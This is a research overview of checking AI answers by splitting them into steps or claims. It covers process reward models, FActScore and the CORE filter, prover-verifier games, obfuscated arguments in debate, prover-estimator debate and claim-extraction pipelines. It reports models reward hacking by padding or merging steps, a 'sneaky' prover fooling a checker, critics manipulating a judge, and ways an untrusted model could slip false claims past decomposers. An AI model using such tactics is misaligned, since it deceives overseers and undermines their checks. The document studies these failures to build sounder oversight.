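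Rahman and colleagues observed the runaway growth under the third reward and the collapse under the fourth when the rewards had no "step penalties", but they give no formula for these penalties. A fixed penalty per step would discourage padding and encourage merging, so it could improve one reward and make another worse.

In the first row, the reward ignores the number of steps, but the answering model found another way to exploit it. When asked how many minutes a walk would take, it gave the walker's speed and then correctly multiplied a small matrix, and the scoring model gave the reply full marks. Both scoring models that judged step by step were giving perfect rewards within 100 updates, while accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring replies to contain exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this exploit.

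With that rule in place, basing the reward only on the overall verdict gave an average of 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent when the reward was based on known answers. The scoring model did better when it judged each step before the whole. So judging each step can help even when the reward depends only on the overall verdict.

### Other remedies

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several more ways to stop models from collecting reward for correct but unnecessary steps. One caps high step ratings so that they can't pile up. Another rewards the difference between neighbouring ratings. The total then depends only on the first and last ratings, so steps in between add nothing. A third trains the scoring model to give the same rating whatever the length.

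Some systems use step ratings only to compare solutions that reach the correct answer. Padding then doesn't help a wrong solution, but the trainers must know the correct answer, and for a legal opinion or a research report they usually don't. *rePIRL* (2026) averages the step rewards instead of adding them up when it updates the scoring model. Averaging removes the reward for length alone, but if the average also set the answering model's reward, adding trivial steps would still increase that reward.

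A good benchmark result doesn't show that a scoring model can withstand this kind of training. Cheng and colleagues' scoring model was slightly better at finding the first error in a solution than the best model in the benchmark's published results, but the models they trained still learned to say "Thank you." *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations don't test how a fixed scoring model behaves when an author optimises solutions against it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) proposes testing this directly. Ratings should stay the same when a solution becomes wordier without changing its meaning, and fall when someone inserts an invented step. They should also resist text designed to inflate them, and a model trained on them should become more accurate.

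### "Biden is a human"

Fact-checking researchers noticed the padding problem a little earlier. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, because the score is an average.

To see how easily a model could do this, they wrote a few uninformative or repetitive sample biographies and used them to create training data for two models, Mistral 7B and the older GPT-2. They then scored the same texts with their filter, also called CORE.

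| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 beat a far stronger model by stating the obvious. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before it can repeat it. These models learned padding from examples, so the experiment shows that padding can raise a score, but not that a model would discover it when optimized for a higher score.

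The filter counts only informative and distinct claims. A second model estimates how likely each claim is, given only statements that hold for nearly anyone, such as "this person exists". Less likely claims get more weight, and the filter drops claims that follow from those statements. From the rest, it picks the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. For example, it reduces ten copies of "Biden is a human" to one, and drops that one too because it applies to everybody.

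The weights also penalize a text that covers every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed heads and tails, a fact-checker could split this into two claims, find one true, and score the text at 50 per cent. The filter keeps the combined claim instead because it is far less likely than either part, so the text scores zero.

Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the true facts in some biographies and then added padding. The altered biographies could get a higher ordinary score than the originals, but never a higher filtered score.

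The filter also takes some credit from honest answers, whose score on medical questions fell from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. Off-topic facts would pass the basic filter if they were distinct, surprising and true, so the researchers added an optional relevance test. The filter also depends on its language models judging correctly which claims imply others, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every trick.

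Later work addresses the same concern in training. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a reward for long factual answers in which a language model judges precision, level of detail and relevance together. This discourages empty text more directly than rewarding precision alone, but it depends on the judge's assessment of how much detail is enough.

### Training a model to convince a checker

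Other researchers reward a model directly for convincing a checker. An early example with language models is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues. They trained a small checker to predict whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the checker accepted. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

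The researchers conclude that getting answers right is in tension with making solutions easy to judge, which is one reason to separate training for solving from training for explaining. People's accuracy in judging the solutions doesn't show whether the step structure changed, because wording, the number of steps and where the steps break can all make a solution easier or harder to judge. To find out, someone could take both provers' solutions from before and after training, split them with the same fixed rule, and compare the number and length of the steps.

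Later work has extended the contest between generator and checker to single steps. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests* mentions a method that trains a generator and a scoring model together, so that the generator produces wrong steps that are increasingly hard to catch. Another method, RL Tango, trains the solver and the checker together and divides the step rewards by the number of steps. *ScalePRM* took its fourth reward, which led to single-step solutions, from RL Tango. Rahman and colleagues kept their scoring model fixed, and a checker that kept learning might have started to reject such solutions. Still, their result is the clearest evidence here that rewarding a model for a checker's approval can change how it divides its answers into steps.

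Training on human feedback carries a similar risk. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work in which such training made models more persuasive, so people accepted their wrong answers more often.

### Exploiting a score and intending to deceive

A model could produce all of these results without intending to deceive anyone. If solutions that happen to contain fewer double line breaks get higher rewards, training makes such solutions more likely, and after enough updates the breaks disappear. Cheng and colleagues write that the model learns to avoid the breaks "deliberately", but their experiments don't test whether the avoidance is intentional.

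In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models have to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they can cheat by editing the test so that it always passes. The paper defines a run as reward hacking if the test gives a reward of 1 and the true reward is 0, regardless of the model's intent. By this definition, the wrong answer about the walk is hacking, since it earned full marks, but the 39-step solution isn't, because its answer was right.

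That correct solution suggests that the model tends to write more steps in general, though one example is weak evidence. Intent would be more plausible if a model padded its wrong answers more than its right ones, or padded only when it was told that a checker would count the steps. Researchers could test both by comparing step counts between right and wrong answers, and between prompts with and without a description of the scoring rule. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of a plan can also help, but Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that training against such monitoring may teach a model to hide its exploits.

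The distinction doesn't affect soundness, but it does affect how long a remedy is likely to last. Changing the formula may end a habit, whereas a model that intends to get a false answer accepted would look for another weakness. Ordinary training can also lead models to exploit one weakness after another, as it did when they moved from repeated text to near-synonyms, so a remedy needs testing against a model trained on the new reward.

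## What if nobody can find the flaw in the split?

In most of the debates described so far, the honest debater could find the flaw but needed better rules to show it to the judge. Those rules don't help when a dishonest debater splits a false answer into pieces, at least one of which must be false, and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

### The RSA-2048 example

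Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that the security company RSA published as a factoring challenge. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 8,051 were prime, 2 to the power 8,050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 has smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal what they are.

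Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He picks a number X and splits the claim:

- Root: RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than itself.
  - Piece: it has no prime factor up to X.
  - Piece: it has no prime factor above X.
  - Glue claim: every possible factor is either at most X or above X.

The glue claim is true, no word changes its meaning, and the cases leave nothing out. The honest debater has run the quick test, so she knows at least one piece is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the flaw is equally likely to be on either side.

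An honest debater who could always name the false piece could factor the number. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the second piece needs to run only from X to the square root. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor up to its square root, so exactly one piece is false. The debater could set X halfway, keep the half with the factor, and repeat until she found it. For 8,051, whose square root is just under 90, at most seven correct answers would lead her to 83, and 83 × 97 = 8,051. For RSA-2048, about a thousand would be enough.

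Since she can't do this, she has to guess a side in every round and almost always ends up in a range with no factor. She can still present the quick test with a proof that it works. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step of her proof must be wrong, though he can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The judge would then treat the dishonest debater's failure to find an error as evidence for her proof, but wouldn't treat her failure to find a factor as evidence for his ranges. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike.

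### A recipe for other false claims

In general, the debater picks a claim that would support the answer and that is probably true if the answer is right, but about 50 per cent likely if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in logic. Let F be the false answer and A a claim that nobody can settle. The debater asserts A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Together these establish F, so the glue claim is valid, and exactly one of them is false. He then uses two more unsettled claims, B and C, to split each assertion in two:

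| If the truth is | The only false piece is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row has a probability of one in four. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 pieces is false. Checking every piece would expose the flaw, but checking one piece almost never will, as with the inflated count that a debater spread over many short ranges.

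As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in the trees they drew except by going through every node.

### Why a long honest argument looks the same

A true answer may also need a long argument in which a single error would be fatal. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 true pieces and an obfuscated one has 999 true pieces and one false one. In both cases the opponent objects that something is wrong but can't say where. The judge checks 100 pieces at random. The honest argument always passes, and the obfuscated one passes nine times out of ten. A judge who started undecided and finds no error should be only about 53 per cent confident that the argument is the honest one.

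The judge also needs to be very accurate on single pieces. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 nodes, with less than half the tree written out. The largest gap between the debaters' estimates for a final piece was about 100 per cent against 96, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

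Researchers also looked for other differences between honest and obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument doesn't give the debater's real reasons for believing the answer, but an honest expert often has to leave hers out too, because they rest on intuitions that a layperson can't check. For example, after working on many physics problems, she might feel that a particular way of dividing the question is messy. That feeling may be good evidence, but she can't turn it into steps for the judge.

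Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find any flaw in it, so the argument must be small, or so robust that it fails only when many pieces are false. If the judge can make enough random checks to find a flaw, they add, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have a model check every step.

### When the overseer splits the question

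Even an honest author can produce a split whose flaw nobody can find. In amplification, a training method that Christiano and others proposed in 2018, an overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI assistant answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. The next assistant learns to give the combined answer directly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) points out that the method relies on humans to do the splitting, so the split comes from the trusted side.

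Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments limit amplification as well. A reply under their post explains that this happens because a split can include questions the assistant doesn't know how to answer. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a huge number is prime and divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges. The assistant finds no factor in any range and answers "none here" each time. If exactly one range contains a factor, 999 answers are right, but together the answers wrongly imply that the number is prime. The overseer can't always tell this tree of answers from one that leads to a true answer without unpacking the whole tree.

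Asking the assistant for probabilities would help. If it is 99.9 per cent sure of each of the 1,000 answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. The overseer then knows that the conclusion is shaky, even though nobody has found the false answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and four colleagues, revised July 2026) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only states how likely each piece is to be true. The prover, which wrote the split, has to show that these estimates are wrong.

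1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small starting reward if its answer matches a random draw at that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few pieces.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the pieces, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
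4. A trusted program draws true or false for each piece at those probabilities, and works out whether the claim above them holds. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks the piece whose probability seems most wrong, and the debate moves on to that piece.
6. In the last round the judge settles the remaining piece directly. The prover gains or loses by the size of the estimator's error, depending on whether it named the right direction.

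The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so the judge's own verdict counts most. In the last round, the prover must also supply its evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. Like cross-examination, this stops it from adjusting its argument to the point under attack.

Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Neither model knows which. The estimator has run the quick test, so it gives the root a probability of 0. It gives each piece 0.9 and adds that exactly one piece is false. These estimates agree with each other, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. (If the estimator had treated the pieces as independent, all ten would hold with a probability of 0.35, and the prover could have profited from the mismatch with 0.)

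The prover then picks a range, say one that the judge can settle directly, and has to say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If it says too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range has no factor and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If it says too high, the average is also zero. The prover gets no starting reward either, because the estimator gave its answer a probability of zero. So the estimator can keep the prover's average reward at zero without finding the flaw.

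If the prover knew which range contained the factor, it could pick that range, say the estimate was too high, and gain 0.9 every time. The protocol therefore works only if the estimator knows what the prover knows. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the ordinary case to reviewing a program written as one giant function, which is probably full of bugs, though even its author may not know where they are.

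### Why some true arguments lose

The estimator can also cast doubt on a true answer without identifying a flaw. If a proof has ten correct steps, the estimator can give each one a 0.9 chance of being correct and claim that exactly one is wrong. The root claim then seems certainly false, even though each estimate is off by only 0.1. The same estimates would be sensible if the proof did contain a hidden flaw.

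The guarantee for true answers therefore requires a stable split. Suppose the estimator's probability for each piece is within ε of the truth. The split is ρ-stable if the claim above the pieces then comes out wrong with probability at most ρε, however the estimator arranges the dependence between pieces. The table shows this for nine true pieces, each of which the estimator gives a 10 per cent chance of being false.

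| The claim holds if | Greatest chance that it comes out false | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine pieces are true | 90% | 9 |
| At least seven are true | 30% | 3 |
| At least five are true | 18% | 1.8 |
| At least one is true | 10% | 1 |

A chain of reasoning is the least stable kind of argument, while one with plenty of spare evidence is much more stable. The theory of Boolean functions measures this with fractional block sensitivity. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) examines its role in debate.

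Stability limits how much an estimator can shrink an error by spreading it across the pieces of a claim. Suppose ρ is 2 and the estimator gives a true root claim a probability of 0. If its estimates for the pieces are consistent with that, one of them must be off by at least 1/2. When the prover picks that piece, some piece in the next round must be off by at least 1/4, and after ten rounds the error may be down to about 1/1,000. But the stakes double each round, so an error of 1/1,000 in the last round is penalized as much as an error of 1 at the start. If each claim instead depends on nine steps, all of which must hold, the error can shrink ninefold every round, and doubling the stakes would not make up for it.

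### What the theorems guarantee

The two main results apply to questions where either a yes or a no has a proof that a program can check with the help of human judgments. The tree has *d* levels.

Completeness assumes that the prover can answer every question that comes up in its tree and that each split is ρ-stable. On questions where both hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator's strategy or computing power.

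Soundness doesn't need stability, and it holds even if the dishonest prover's pieces are too hard for anyone to settle. For every prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below *p*/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that lies on a fifth of the questions therefore earns at most 80 per cent of the honest reward, plus the margin.

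The proof starts with an estimator that considers all outcomes equally likely. Whenever the prover's strategy can distinguish the estimates from the truth by more than a set amount, the estimator shifts them in the direction that the strategy reveals. The number of shifts is limited, so the finished estimator is not much more complex than the prover. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but training has to find one. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for splits into *q* pieces, which is 512 for three pieces and more than a billion for ten, so each split must have few pieces.

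The most important result for training concerns an equilibrium in which the prover chooses its strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. If each of the two assumptions fails on no more than 1 per cent of questions, and training gets close enough to the equilibrium, the prover answers fewer than 5 per cent of questions wrongly. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of formal proof because, like the mistake budget for step checkers, it limits how many questions the prover gets wrong but not which ones.

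The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The old definition of stability limited the estimator's error on the conditional probability of each piece, given the outcomes of the earlier pieces. The corrected definition limits only the error on each piece's overall, or marginal, probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

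The two definitions differ when pieces can fail together. For example, a claim might hold if at least five of nine pieces are true. Under the old definition, if each piece has at most a 10 per cent chance of failing whatever happened to the others, five or more fail less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Under the corrected definition, only the overall chance of each failure is 10 per cent, so the estimator can assign probabilities that make five pieces fail at once 18 per cent of the time. The old definition could therefore make an argument look far more stable than it was when the estimator gave joint failures a high probability. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated stability with an argument that turned 90 per cent confidence in each piece into 95 per cent confidence in the whole. The corrected definition doesn't guarantee this, because all the pieces might fail in the same 10 per cent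 of cases.

### Objections and replies

The protocol rejects some true answers because the arguments for them are unstable. Suppose 1,001 people vote and the winner gets 501 votes. A tree with one piece per ballot has a ρ of 501, because one misread ballot changes the result. With 701 votes for the winner, 201 ballots would have to change, and ρ would be about 3.5. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges this limitation and presents it as an error on the safe side, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. The prover needs only one stable split, so it might win with other evidence, such as a recount. The paper suggests using Lean for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

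Barnes, who had run the original experiments, was impressed by the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, but commented that she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that the original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a protocol could always be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in her own post and ruled out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step.

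The 2026 version only partly answers that last objection. It no longer excludes a nine-step proof, but gives it a ρ of 9. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With nine pieces per split and five levels, that factor is 59,049, the same as when the opponent picks pieces at random. With a ρ of 1.8, it is about 19. So the protocol may admit a long proof, but it saves no work compared with picking pieces at random.

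Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's inventors, agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. He said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and he hoped for more tests with people and for datasets that probe obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who had written related work with Irving, asked whether Barnes had already assumed that only completeness was at risk. He thought that even if she had, the result should still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. She also acknowledged that her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

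Nobody knows how often such arguments exist. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters see the textbook's proof and the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but different proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

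Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context would help. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. A third commenter worried that the prover, because it writes the pieces, could exploit a consistent bias in the judges, such as one towards cheerful claims. Irving called this a big issue that the protocol by itself doesn't resolve.

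*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) names obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and studies protocols with a single prover instead. Those who want to rely on debate still have to deal with obfuscated arguments, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a protocol without them among its requirements.

### Experiments with models

Guan and Hou trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) in a version of prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages that often ran to several thousand words. The prover claimed that one option was correct and split that claim into smaller ones, and larger commercial models judged the final pieces by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on every batch of debates and the prover on every fifth.

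The estimator didn't learn to give reliable probabilities. Its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in the published sample debate its guesses were near 0.5 even though it had the passage. The prover's behaviour hardly changed. Its pieces also drifted, and a piece at the second level had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. A checker could catch this by asking at every level whether the pieces would establish the claim above them.

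Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure. Their evidence for that is thin, because they also list small models, shallow trees and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They don't think the result refutes the theory. They also didn't plant any hidden flaws, so the experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train but doesn't test how well it works against obfuscation.

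*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, reports better results with a simpler debate. One model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a judge model reads the exchange. When a model was trained against the judge alone, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and fell. With a critic, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there, closing about 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the known answers.

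The critic learned to manipulate the judge too, by using capital letters and calling flaws "catastrophic". The team had to limit the length of the criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the limit might also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. This debate doesn't test obfuscated arguments either, because nobody splits the answer into ever smaller claims and the judge sees everything. Guan and Hou propose such a test, with deep trees, hidden flaws and pieces that differ greatly in how hard they are to check, but only once simpler debates train stably.

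## Does a separate decomposer do better?

With a separate decomposer, the claims to be checked aren't chosen by a model that may be biased toward getting its answer accepted. Good decomposers rarely add claims that the answer doesn't make, but they leave a lot out. In a test on answers written by Microsoft's Copilot, the most accurate of four decomposers missed about an eighth of the checkable content, and the most cautious missed more than two fifths. It is harder to say whether a separate decomposer does better than the answering model splitting its own answer, because the comparisons are only between separate decomposers.

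### From answer to verdict

Suppose a model is asked about a clinic in Leeds and writes: "Thankfully, the clinic opened a second site in 2013. It treats 4,000 patients a year." A typical fact-checking pipeline goes through five stages:

1. Select the sentences that contain something checkable. Both do, though "thankfully" is an opinion and drops out.
2. Make each sentence self-contained, so that someone could check it without reading the rest. "The clinic" becomes "the clinic in Leeds". "It" is harder, because the 4,000 patients might belong to the whole clinic or only to the second site.
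3. Extract the separate claims.
4. Verify each claim by looking up evidence and judging whether the evidence supports it.
5. Aggregate the verdicts into a score or a single verdict.

Claimify, the extractor by Metropolitansky and Larson, covers the first three stages. It handles words like "it" unusually. A language model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading of the sentence. If so, it rewrites the sentence, usually putting inferred context in brackets so the checker can see which words aren't the author's. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even the parts that were clear.

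Discarding ambiguous sentences is a sensible precaution when the author is honest, but an untrusted model could keep a false claim off the list by wording it ambiguously. The checker can prevent this by sending every discarded sentence back for rewording and treating it as unsupported until it is clear. Claimify labels these sentences "Cannot be disambiguated", so they are easy to find.

### Three tests of an extraction

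Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims by entailment, coverage and self-containment. Entailment means the claims must be true if the source text is true. Their version of coverage counts only checkable information and penalizes claims that include opinions. Self-containment, which they call decontextualization, means that a claim has the context it needs to get the right verdict.

They illustrate coverage with the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes":

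| Extraction | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The American flag is iconic. The American flag has numerous stars and stripes. | Keeps an opinion and loses both numbers |
| Good | The American flag contains 50 stars. The American flag contains 13 stripes. | Keeps both numbers and drops the opinion |

The bad extraction passes the entailment test, since both claims follow from the sentence. But if the model had written "51 stars", the bad extraction would be the same and "numerous stars" would still be true, so the error would go undetected. The coverage test catches the bad extraction by breaking the sentence into elements ("50 stars", "13 stripes", "iconic") and checking whether the claims express each one.

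Missing context can also produce a false pass. From the sentence "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", a decomposer might extract "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim would pass on evidence about the wrong man. Searching for the full sentence as well reveals the error, as with the museum guidebook.

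All three tests can still miss the loss of a relation between claims. Suppose an answer states that a factory closed because the river flooded, and the decomposer extracts "the factory closed" and "the river flooded". Both claims follow from the sentence and make sense alone, and the coverage test catches the missing relation only if it lists "because" as a separate element. The checker can look for such losses by asking whether the claims together imply the original sentence. Here they don't, since the factory might have closed before the river flooded.

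This is the glue claim again, and it shows why entailment isn't enough. Entailment ensures that a true answer yields only true claims. Guarding against a false answer requires the reverse, that the answer must be true if all its claims are. The fact-checking survey *SoK* found no criterion for truth-preserving splits in its 121 works. It suggests stating the property in natural logic, which reasons directly on the wording of sentences, and testing existing decomposers against it. Its search ended in August 2026, and it cautions that such a criterion may exist outside its collection.

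*SoK* also notes that making a claim self-contained usually settles who or what it is about, but not its scope. "Unemployment is falling" may be true over a year but false over a quarter, or true of the first published figures but false of the revised ones. An author can exploit this by leaving out the time period, so the checker refuses any claim about a trend that doesn't give its dates and data source.

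### Error rates

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on 396 Copilot answers, using GPT-4o for all of them. DnD uses a single prompt to split a sentence and add its context. SAFE extracts claims with a prompt based on FActScore's and adds context in a separate prompt. VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

| Extractor | Claims tested | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable elements covered | All elements handled correctly |
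|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 76.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 64.7% |

The last column also reflects whether the extractor kept opinions and other uncheckable material out of the claims. DnD and SAFE did badly on this, partly because their prompts have no instructions for sentences without a factual claim. DnD extracted claims from nearly all of those sentences.

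A decomposer that invents a false claim may cause a true answer to fail, which weakens completeness, while one that omits a false claim may let a false answer pass, which weakens soundness. VeriScore's near-perfect entailment is therefore less reassuring when the author is untrusted, because VeriScore leaves 44 per cent of the checkable elements unchecked. Claimify misses 12 per cent on average over ordinary text, but an author who knew which phrasings it tends to miss could use them deliberately.

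All four methods were weak at producing self-contained claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the claims for missing context, using Google to find evidence. For 6.5 per cent of Claimify's claims, the evidence supported the short version but not the full one, which can let errors through. For another 5 per cent, it supported the full version but not the short one. For a further 7.9 per cent, both versions had support, but the evidence found for the short version didn't support the full one, as with the two Millers. Claimify did only slightly better than the others, with satisfactory results for about 81 per cent of its claims compared with about 78 per cent for theirs.

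GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them, so the grader may miss some of the extractors' mistakes. However, the researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 97 per cent of the coverage labels on 80 sentences.

In specialised fields, which claims a decomposer omits can matter more than how many. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for long answers to veterinary questions. It cites earlier work in which FActScore's method produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims on medical text, while VeriScore and CORE, the filter against padding, frequently omitted claims. The checker therefore doesn't filter claims. Its decomposer receives the earlier part of the answer, back to the last heading, to help it work out what words like "it" refer to.

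VetScore then rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The weight of a claim is its rating raised to the power 2.426, chosen so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose an answer contains an unsupported drug dose rated 5 and four supported background claims rated 1. A plain mean gives the answer 0.8, and VetScore gives it about 0.07. But if the decomposer misses the dose, the answer scores 1, because the weights apply only to claims on the list. Someone should therefore also check that every dose in the answer appears in a claim.

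### The same texts, different scores

Older work had already shown how much the decomposer can affect a score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several decomposers on 500 biographies from each of twelve language models of the time. Depending on the decomposer, the average FActScore for the same texts ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 per cent, and the number of claims per biography ranged from about 20 to 44.

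Most of that spread comes from one method, which used a grammar parser to find the claims and a language model to tidy them up. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and, from a mention of civil rights, "Rights are civil". The decomposers that only prompted a language model gave averages between 33.0 and 35.3. But the choice of method could change which model scored higher. With FActScore's own decomposer, GPT-4's biographies scored 55.9 and those of Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model, scored 46.9. With the parser-based method, GPT-4 scored 35.6 and Alpaca 36.5.

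Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping every claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This raised the average score under FActScore's decomposer from 35.3 to 38.0, so the answering models had been losing marks for things they never wrote. But dropping claims can't restore those the decomposer missed, and when the researchers split two sentences by hand, they found claims that every automatic method had missed.

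### Does splitting help the checker?

The best evidence that a separate decomposer does better comes from checking answers against a fixed set of documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer into claims and compares each claim first with short overlapping stretches of the documents, then with the documents as a whole. It flags the answer if any claim is unsupported or contradicted. The decomposer doesn't see the documents, so it can't adjust a claim to fit the evidence, and it is instructed to preserve negations, quantities, dates and words like "may".

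In one of their examples, an answer about the rules for a free trial claims that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. One sentence in the rules restricts the extension to the free trial, another requires users to be new and verified, and a third sets the length at seven days. No short passage contains all of this, so the system finds support for the claim only when it reads the rules as a whole.

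On 408 answers, the system reached an F1 score of 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best of the other detectors. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are flawed, here 0.845, with the share of flawed answers that were flagged, here 0.718. So the system missed more than a quarter of the flawed answers. On a set of 2,675 answers, its lead was narrower, at 0.845 to 0.724. Yu and colleagues credit most of the gain to checking separate claims against short stretches of text. Since the system splits both the answer and the documents, these results don't show what splitting the answer alone would achieve.

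Other results are less favourable, and *SoK* describes the evidence as mixed, because splitting can add more noise than it removes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several decomposers on six sets of texts. FActScore's prompt produced about 23 claims per text and led to an average F1 of 65.5 per cent. DyDecomp, a system trained to decide when to split, produced fewer than two claims per text and reached 65.9. VeriScore's prompt produced about eight and reached 69.8. Very fine and very coarse splits both seem to do worse than moderate ones, though the three systems also differ in other ways.

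The length of the answer mattered more than the choice of decomposer. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts) ranged from 68 to 85 per cent on single sentences from biographies. On long Copilot answers, no decomposer scored above about 56 per cent, and guessing would score 50.

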